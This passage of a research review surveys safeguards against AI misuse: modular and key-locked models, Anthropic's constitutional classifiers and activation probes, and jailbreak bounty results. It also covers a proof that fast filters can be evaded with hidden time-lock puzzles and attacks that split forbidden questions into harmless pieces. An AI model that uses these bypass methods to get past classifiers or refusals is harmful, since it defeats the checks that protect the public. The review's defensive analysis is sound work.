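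The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a rare programming language, stood in for a company's private code. After a single training run, the model could approximate five models trained separately on filtered data, both in the capabilities it kept and in those it lost. The four modules can be switched on independently, giving 16 combinations. Turning on the other three modules barely affected the model's ability in virology.

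That was an advantage over the closest competing method, which trains a small adapter (a set of extra weights) for each subject on top of a frozen model. The adapters matched filtering equally well when used one at a time, but generally interfered with each other when the researchers combined them.

The difference was bigger when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measure what a model still knows about a subject by the fraction of training an ordinary model needs to predict it equally well. Without the relevant modules, their model scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, so it still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. Filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. Absorption probably explains the difference, though the researchers haven't tested this directly.

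They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In the larger models, switching a subject off removed more of it, relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and retraining recovered less. This is the best evidence so far that the approach could work in large models, but the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each. Their simulated attacker also had about half a million tokens on each removed subject regardless of model size, so the attack became weaker relative to the training data as the models grew. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 600 times as much text.

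### Experts that the router cannot choose

A developer can't route the gradients of a model it has already trained, but it can add a restricted part to the model. In August 2026, two independent researchers did this with mixture-of-experts models in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026). Many layers of such a model contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores.

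Huang and Singh froze all the weights of two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then added 16 private experts to each of two layers and trained only these, on examples of using software tools. For each request, a system outside the model checks whether the user has permission. If not, it sets every private expert's score to minus infinity before the router chooses, so the router can never pick one. Refusal training can't completely rule out a forbidden word, because it only lowers the word's score by a finite amount.

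The researchers tried to get past this barrier in 64 scenarios, for example by claiming to be an administrator in the prompt or by leaving out the permission data. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system had to deny access. An adapter with an on-off switch was less reliable. It ran 1,225 times when it was supposed to be off, although this was only 0.04 per cent of the number of times it ran when on.

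Huang and Singh claim only that their method controls access to the private experts. They do not claim that it removes knowledge, because the public part of the model may already have the same ability. For Qwen, the private experts raised the success rate from 50.7 to 72.0 per cent on one test of tool use and from 56 to 61 per cent on another. On a third test, which the researchers used only once, the model succeeded in 15.0 per cent of cases without the private experts and 14.4 per cent with them. The method blocked unauthorised access perfectly on that test too, but this would not have lowered an unauthorised user's success rate.

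This design makes sense for dangerous knowledge only if the public part of the model lacks that knowledge. A developer would have to filter it out of the pretraining data and then teach it to the private experts. These experiments covered only tool use, so we don't yet know whether 16 experts in two layers could hold a subject as large as virology.

### A password in the prompt

A much simpler design is to give authorised users a password and train the model to use the restricted capability only when the prompt contains it. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a password of ten random tokens, which users put in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). They fine-tuned three Llama models to answer medical questions in detail when the password was present and refuse when it was absent.

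In normal use, the Llama 3 version chose correctly between answering and refusing 99.8 per cent of the time on a mixture of medical and other questions, and its general abilities hardly changed. It also refused every medical question that came with a wrong password, in tests of ten wrong passwords at each of three lengths.

But this kind of password only adds an exception to refusal training. The medical knowledge is in the same weights for everyone, and only trained refusal keeps it from people without the password. Guessing ten random tokens would be hopeless, but an attacker doesn't need to guess them if a jailbreak or some fine-tuning can produce an answer without them. Liu and colleagues tested guessing but not these easier routes. Greenblatt and colleagues, in a 2024 study that El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) cite, recovered abilities from password-locked models by fine-tuning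 them on a small number of examples.

### A key that rearranges the weights

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, published in June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues replace the password with a key that changes the model itself. Everyone can download the same weights. The key is a list of swaps that an authorised user's software makes between attention heads and neurons in different layers. The swaps move about 5 per cent of the parameters and give the model abilities that the downloaded version lacks.

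Swapping parts of a finished model would ruin it, so the researchers train both arrangements from the start. In pretraining, both learn from the same public text, but the movable weights learn only in the rearranged model. The public arrangement therefore comes to rely on the other 95 per cent. Next, the researchers freeze that 95 per cent and train the movable weights on private data, again in the rearranged model. This stage minimises

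L_private + β × D

where L_private is the rearranged model's loss on the private data, D measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have drifted from what they were after pretraining, and β sets the balance between the two.

The models had 180 million and 650 million parameters, too few for any dangerous skill, so the researchers used harmless substitutes. The larger model learned Spanish with the key, but without it the model's Spanish did not improve and its English did not get worse. The smaller model memorised facts about 400 invented people and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

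El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the smaller model in three ways:

- They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the invented people and asked about the other half. It recalled none of them, even after 100 passes through the data. When Deeb and Roger tried the same kind of attack on unlearned models, it brought back 88 per cent of the accuracy from before unlearning.
- They applied random parts of the key. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90 per cent of it.
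- They looked for the movable weights by size. This identified them only partly, and didn't reveal which ones to swap.

The comparison with Deeb and Roger is not quite fair, because the model learned the facts about invented people in fine-tuning, and such facts are harder to recover than those learned in pretraining. The researchers also offer no mathematical proof that the key is secure, and a serious attacker could combine clues from the weights with a systematic search for the swaps.

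Training the rearranged model at every twentieth step adds only about 5 per cent to the computation and works nearly as well as training it at every step. The public arrangement also needs about 6 per cent more training steps to match an ordinary model.

The key protects only what the model learns in the private stage. Both arrangements are trained on the whole pretraining corpus, so if a filter misses a virology paper there, users without the key can also access what the model learned from it. Gradient routing might have confined that knowledge to a removable part of the model.

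### A library instead of a module

A developer could also keep the sensitive knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use an abstract excluded from their training data once it was in the prompt. A developer could therefore store sensitive papers in a database and let the model search it only for vetted users. This needs no special training beyond filtering the data, and the developer could add or withdraw documents at any time and keep a record of every search.

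However, letting a model look up papers does not replace training it on the field. O'Brien and colleagues' questions each came from a single abstract, while a vaccine researcher may need the model to connect findings from hundreds of papers or notice that one of them is wrong. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start. That evidence concerns fine-tuning, but if it also holds for searching, a library would serve experts less well than a module. It would probably still be good enough for many factual questions.

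### What remains when a part is off

Deleting a part removes only what the rest of the model hasn't learned. Suppose training on recipes for ordinary bread had already moved the shared weight in the two-block model to 0.6. The sourdough block would then learn only the remaining 0.4, and deleting that block would leave an answer of 0.6.

A small experiment by Roland and colleagues shows how large this remainder can be. They trained a model with 26 million parameters on children's stories and gave each of four themes, such as encounters with aliens, its own module. With a theme's module off, the model predicted stories on that theme as well as an ordinary model did 77 per cent of the way through its training. Models that had never seen the theme did as well as an ordinary model at 78 per cent. Most of a story about aliens is ordinary English, so neither method could remove much more. After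 fine-tuning, the figure was 86 per cent for the model with the module off, 87 per cent for models that had never seen the theme, and 98 per cent for a model that had gone through unlearning.

Switching off a module therefore removes about as much as good filtering would have, and much more than unlearning does. It also has filtering's weaknesses. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the model may work out some of it from general biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than a filter can, and so preserve more of the useful biology. But they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. Roland and colleagues add that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, perhaps no method can separate them.

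Two further gaps make it hard to say how this would affect a novice. First, Roland and colleagues don't know how their modules would respond to post-training, which every public chatbot goes through and which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Second, most of the evidence for routing consists of prediction losses. A model can become much worse at predicting virology papers and still answer the few questions a novice is stuck on. Only tests with people could show how often that happens, and these experiments included none.

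### Who holds the key

The designs differ most in what happens when someone breaks the rules.

| Design | Who controls access | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Modules or private experts on the developer's service | The developer | A stolen login works until the developer blocks it; stolen weights include every part |
| Modules deleted before the weights become public | Nobody | There is nothing left to leak |
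| Password in the prompt | Every authorised user | Anyone can use the password until the developer blocks it or trains the model to accept another |
| Key to public weights | Every authorised user | Anyone with a copy of the weights can use the key permanently |
| Restricted library | The developer | A stolen login works until the developer blocks it; copied documents stay out |

On a developer's service, the barrier is only as reliable as the system that decides who has permission. Huang and Singh warn that their method would fail if the identity service were compromised, and that it can't stop an authorised user from passing answers to someone else.

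A key to public weights carries the greatest risk. El Feghali and colleagues present the key's small size as an advantage because it makes access easy to distribute. The key for their larger model takes up about 13 kilobytes, and they estimate 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. But a file that small is also easy to post on a forum. The developer could release new weights with a new key, but the old key would still unlock copies that people had already downloaded, so one careless or malicious user could unlock the model for every novice. The researchers say that real deployments would need careful key management, but they don't explain how to achieve it.

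For open-weight models, it is safer to delete the sensitive module before release and keep the complete model on a controlled service. The public copy then has nothing hidden to unlock, so an attacker has to train it on the subject, as with a model trained on filtered data.

All of these designs are still at the research stage. Two of Roland's co-authors work at Anthropic, which also provided computing power for the larger experiments, so at least one major developer is interested. But Roland and colleagues haven't verified that the method works in a production system, and they warn that building it into one would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. According to El Feghali and colleagues, developers currently separate users more crudely, giving the public a restricted model and privileged users a more capable one through a closed service.

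## Classifiers that check requests and answers

A developer that runs its own service can check the text going into and out of a model without changing the model's weights. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) notes that this lets the developer respond to a new jailbreak by updating the check instead of retraining the model. The check is usually a classifier, often a language model smaller than the one it guards. Anthropic has described its own classifiers in two detailed papers, published a year apart.

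### From written rules to a trained classifier

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what users may and may not get from the model. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives an example in which the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The rules on allowed content keep the classifier from blocking everything related to the forbidden topic.

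A language model without refusal training then writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, and answers them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and use another model to invent new attacks. They also add harmless requests collected from contractors to keep false positives down. If a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

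The 2025 system uses two classifiers. One reads the request before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model produces it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service cuts the answer off. Because the check runs while the model is writing, users can start reading before the answer is finished.

The second classifier has to judge unfinished text, although its training examples have only one label for the whole answer. If y is that label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, training minimises

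L = λ × L_text + Σ B(y, pₜ)

where B is −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, and the sum runs over all tokens. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which λ weights and which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from normal language. As training proceeds, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the service works, since one high estimate ends the answer and later tokens can't undo that.

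### Ten questions and 183 attackers

Sharma and colleagues designed their test around non-experts, who need accurate help with most steps of a project. They therefore looked for universal jailbreaks rather than tricks that work on only one question.

Through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that made the model answer all of them. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as high. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

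None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Many of the high scores were higher than the answers' usefulness merited, because the most successful participants had found weaknesses in the grader rather than in the classifiers.

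The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and misuse is easier to block with a classifier that refuses nearly half of ordinary requests than with one that must let them through.

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. Automated jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons questions succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was too little to rule out chance. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. But they covered only chemical weapons. When the rules covered all four kinds of weapon, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent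 of traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got at least one answer spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

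That method might have taken longer to find on a real service. Participants in the demo learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, but a novice with a real project would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its own product, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as people found them.

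Sharma and colleagues use a rough model to estimate what such results mean for a long project. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six questions in ten, so they suppose that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance at every step. If a project needed 20 detailed answers, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it probably exaggerates the protection. It treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but over 30 reports showed a successful attack on the easiest question in the test and only four on the hardest. An attacker could also retry a failed step with a new method.

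### Both sides of the conversation

Further testing showed a weakness in both classifiers. Each judged only one side of the conversation, but some answers look harmless unless one knows the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

Attacks that exploited the old design often made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but it scored 32.3 and 49 per cent under two such attacks. A novice who got past the classifiers this way would receive many more wrong answers. The gap between the two attacks' scores suggests, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, that attackers could find methods that make the answers less inaccurate.

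To compare designs, paid testers attacked each one with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. However, the exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

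### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a developer can save money by looking closely at only a few. In a two-stage system, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes doubtful exchanges to a better one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers per exchange, and q is the share that the first passes on, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

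Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because each one only leads to a check by the second, better classifier. In the first two-stage version, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage used three quarters of this, so the next saving had to come from there.

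Cunningham and colleagues found it in the guarded model's own activations, which the service normally discards after use. A linear probe, the tool with which Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge after unlearning, turns them into a single score:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations for one token, and training sets the w's and b. The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per activation. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

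The probe is hard to train because it must judge every point in an answer, while each training label covers the whole answer. Suppose a harmful and a harmless answer begin with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50 per cent throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight proportional to e^(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions where the probe is confident of harm then dominate the training. The probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the shared paragraph as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm. Averaging also keeps a single odd word from setting off an alarm.

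The best probe let through roughly 1.4 per cent of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, nearly as few as the much larger external classifier. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The two worked better together than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to the second stage, which adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute falls to about 0.055 times that of the better classifier, an eighth of what the first two-stage version used.

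### What the 2026 figures mean

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
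| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 3.5 per cent of the compute that the old classifiers used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, measured on traffic to Claude Opus 4. This saving is the best supported of the gains, and it removes one of the main reasons for leaving such classifiers out.

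The refusal rate comes from a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent rate as an 87 per cent drop from the previous year's 0.38 per cent. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop must have come from something other than the new architecture. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

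The rate of 0.00505 vulnerabilities per thousand queries comes from a single success in about 198,000 queries, after 30 hours of work. At the old system's rate, testers would have expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities in that many queries. If the new system were no better than the old one, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The guarded models, questions and rewards also differed between the two tests. It is reasonable to believe that the new system is stronger, but there is too little data to estimate by how much.

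The rate measures how often testers discovered a working method, but someone who already has the method can use it repeatedly. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Five hundred harmless requests for each dangerous one

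If dangerous requests are rare enough, a classifier with a refusal rate of only 0.05 per cent can still block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the rest. The 95 per cent is close to the result of the 2025 automated tests and the 0.05 per cent is close to the 2026 refusal rate, so no single system has shown both. In a billion requests, 1,000 are dangerous and the classifier stops 950 of them. It also stops about 500,000 harmless ones, roughly 500 for each dangerous request.

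In general, if a share π of requests is dangerous, the classifier catches a share s of them, and it wrongly blocks a share f of the others, then the share of blocked requests that are really dangerous is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In the example, 0.19 per cent of blocked requests are dangerous. Catching every dangerous request would raise this share only to 0.20 per cent. The share of harmless requests that are blocked, f, would have to fall to about one in a million, 500 times lower than the 2026 figure, before half of the blocked requests were dangerous. The result depends just as much on π, the share of all requests that are dangerous, which only the developers can measure. If π were one in 10,000, the classifier would block about five harmless requests for each dangerous one.

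A two-stage design raises the proportion of dangerous exchanges in steps. If the probe sends 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier and misses almost nothing dangerous, dangerous exchanges are about 18 times as common in what the second classifier reads as in all traffic. In the example, this raises the proportion from one exchange in a million to only one in 55,000.

Most people would never notice a classifier that blocks one harmless request in 2,000, but its mistakes aren't spread evenly across subjects. If 1 per cent of all requests were about biology and every false positive were among them, the classifier would block 5 per cent of harmless biology requests, many of them from researchers. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false positives were more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

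In the example, more than 99.8 per cent of blocked requests are innocent, so a single block does not justify banning a user. It could justify a closer look, just as requests flagged by the cascade's first stage are checked further.

### Other checks in use

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more computation examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of an attack. A topic check may be easier to build because it only has to recognise the subject, but it also sends all harmless biology conversations, such as those about homework, to the second stage.

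OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, rely partly on training. In its safety overview, the company reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and the added protection against flagged users still depends on the model refusing.

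A classifier can also send a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains that when the cybersecurity classifiers detect a cyber request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A user with an honest question then gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none, so false positives do less harm and the developer can set a stricter threshold. This approach requires the weaker model to be safe enough to answer such requests.

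Where to set the threshold for blocking remains a matter of judgement. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that it would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5 did at launch. The company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that safety classifiers had interrupted 42 per cent of the FrontierBench benchmark and that the figure then fell to 5 per cent, apparently between Fable 5 and Opus 5. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never interrupted it, so how often classifiers interrupt the same honest work evidently varies widely between companies.

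People who run an open-weight model can attach a ready-made classifier to it, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, tested older versions of both on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34 per cent through and ShieldGemma 79 per cent. When the classifiers checked the answers to those prompts, Llama Guard passed between 59 and 67 per cent and ShieldGemma between 83 and 90 per cent. Some of these answers may have been harmless, so the output figures are an upper limit on the failures. Both classifiers were small (8 and 2 billion parameters) and covered many kinds of harmful content, while Anthropic trained its own for a few narrow subjects. A developer's claim to have a classifier is therefore little guide to how much the classifier stops.

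### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models by attacking them, often together with the developers. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

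However, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute attributes the increase to additional layers of protection, including classifiers like Anthropic's, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

The 40-fold figure compares two different tasks. The expert only had to find and apply a public attack for the first model, but had to invent one for the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to invent an attack, which seems right, but a novice could have copied the public one about as easily as the expert did. The second model's main protection against beginners was that no one had yet published a working method.

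Protection outside biology was far weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's attack team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had built the extra defences for a narrow set of requests. The time needed to break the latest models also varied by provider, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and each of these figures seems to rest on a few attempts by very experienced people.

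More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. In a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on the GPQA benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. It adds that more capable models could be harder to protect if they can understand and produce text that a weaker classifier can't interpret.

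In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Davies gave a figure of ten minutes for harms outside biology, so the six hours may mean that companies have begun to defend cybersecurity as seriously as biology, but the two figures don't establish a trend because they come from different models and possibly different ways of counting.

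### A proof that some requests get through

All of these classifiers have failed at some point, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. Their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful request.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, chooses a starting number r, and locks the message with

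r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows only n has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and more computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the last. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, everyone else has to square ten times. The maker divides 1,024 by 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16, which is the same answer. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large t.

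A forbidden request can be hidden in a puzzle that can look exactly like random noise to any program without the time to solve it. Ordinary requests also contain randomness, since people can phrase the same thing in countless ways. Ball and colleagues show that the puzzle can replace this randomness in an innocent-looking request. To distinguish the result from an ordinary request, a filter would have to recognise the puzzle faster than should be possible. A slower and more powerful model could solve the puzzle and carry out the hidden request.

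This requires time-lock puzzles to exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The published version of 2026 also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, to make the puzzles look random. The filter must be considerably faster than the model and unable to read its weights, and innocent requests must vary enough to hide a puzzle in. In two variants, the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, and even much slower filters fail.

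The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues construct one that searches every request for a puzzle, solves it and obeys, and they accept in the 2025 version that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". In the published version, they reply that a regulator's filter would have to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but a weaker one against a classifier that a developer builds for a single model it knows well.

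They prove a similar result for filters that read answers, even filters more powerful than the model. Here they assume harm that neither the model nor the filter can assess, such as a business plan whose damage becomes clear only after someone carries it out. They concede that filtering is simple when harm is easy to recognise. Harmful instructions that a novice can follow are usually easier to recognise than such a plan.

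The theorem covers only filters that stand outside the model, so it is narrower than Quanta Magazine's conclusion that there will always be a way around any protections a developer builds. It doesn't apply to activation probes, which read the model's internal state. If a model unlocked a hidden request, its activations might show it. No one has proved that a probe would detect this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

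For novices, the proof matters less than the practical weakness behind it. A gap helps only those who find it, and the theorem doesn't establish how long that takes, how many people could do it, or whether the developer would close the gap first. But simple attacks can also exploit the difference in power between a filter and a model. In experiments by Ball and colleagues, attacks loosely modelled on the theory raised the share of jailbreak prompts that got past Llama Guard 2 from 34 per cent to between 66 and 88 per cent. These attacks required no advanced cryptography, and a beginner could copy them. A beginner may not need a jailbreak at all if a harmful project can be split into many requests, each of which a classifier would rightly allow.

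## Tracking what an account asks over time

If sourdough recipes were forbidden, someone could still piece one together by asking separately about fermenting flour and water, handling wet dough, letting bread rise in a fridge, using steam in the oven, and telling when a loaf is done. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time should allow each question, because people who make pizza, ciabatta or ordinary bread ask the same things.

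But the questions together tell the developer more than any one of them does. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants the forbidden recipe, and each question is ten times as common among those users as among everyone else. If people ask the questions independently of one another, the odds that someone who has asked n of them wants the recipe are

10ⁿ / 100,000

One question gives odds of 1 to 10,000, far too low to justify a block, while five give even odds. Real histories are less informative because harmless questions also come in clusters, and someone learning to make pizza might ask three of the five. But a developer that checks each exchange separately can't use this information.

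### How permitted answers add up

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, set out the general argument. They describe a filter as a rule based on a set P of permitted texts. Any text in P passes, and the filter replaces any other text with a refusal. But a forbidden text w consists of smaller pieces e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that joins them:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

If every piece is in P and the user asks for each one in a separate conversation, w never passes through the filter. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the existing one classified every piece correctly. The developer could remove the pieces from P, but the filter would then block pizza and ciabatta too. The number of harmless texts that contain the pieces grows as the pieces get smaller, until they are just letters of the alphabet.

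The argument's main limit, which Glukhov and colleagues accept, is that the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to join them. Anyone who can ask for a recipe letter by letter, for example, must already have it. Novices often don't know what to ask for or how to combine the answers, although the model may tell them. The researchers recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

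A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had a small language model do the splitting and joining. They measured how much it learned from a guarded model about forbidden multiple-choice questions. If p₀ is the probability it gives the right answer beforehand and p₁ the probability afterwards, the leak is

p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

The leakage measure scores a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 as 1.98 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as 0.02, although both are ninefold. In biology, splitting a question into smaller ones leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. Both attacks used the same small model. Splitting set off the filters 0.34 times per attack, and the jailbreak 1.15 times. The researchers also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leaks makes the model less useful to honest users, who need many of the same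 facts.

### A strong model and a weak one

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test around an attacker with two models. The strong model knows the answers but refuses to give them. The weak model, which the attacker runs privately, never refuses but knows too little. It turns a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, sends them to the strong model, and works out a final answer from the replies. The researchers define uplift as

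Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with both models and r(weak) is the share the weak model completes alone.

This measure needs questions that the weak model can't answer and the strong model refuses to answer. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, which is used to test filtering and unlearning, to make them more dangerous. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept the 4,042 on which several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer. Safety-trained versions of Claude refused 1,227 of these. They then kept only the questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity.

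The table shows the share of the biology questions answered correctly for five of the seven strong models, with at most 12 calls to the strong model per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

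Decomposition made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which refused the most and resisted jailbreaks best. It answered about 1 per cent of the original questions but 48.3 per cent of the harmless-looking ones. Better defences against jailbreaks therefore did much less to stop an attacker who split a harmful question into harmless-looking ones.

The uplift is smaller than the table suggests, because the weak model alone scored about 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among four options. That puts the uplift at about 26 points with GPT-5 and 49 with GPT-4o. The answer key also rests on agreement between models rather than on experts. And the multiple-choice questions helped the weak model decide what to ask by listing the possible answers, which a novice with an open-ended project would not have. Still, the experiment weakens the objection that an attacker must know how the pieces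 fit together, since a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers, was able to combine them.

### Judging the user instead of the prompt

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On single prompts, the classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for decomposition attacks. After further training on a fifth of the prompts, it reached 0.89 and 0.76.

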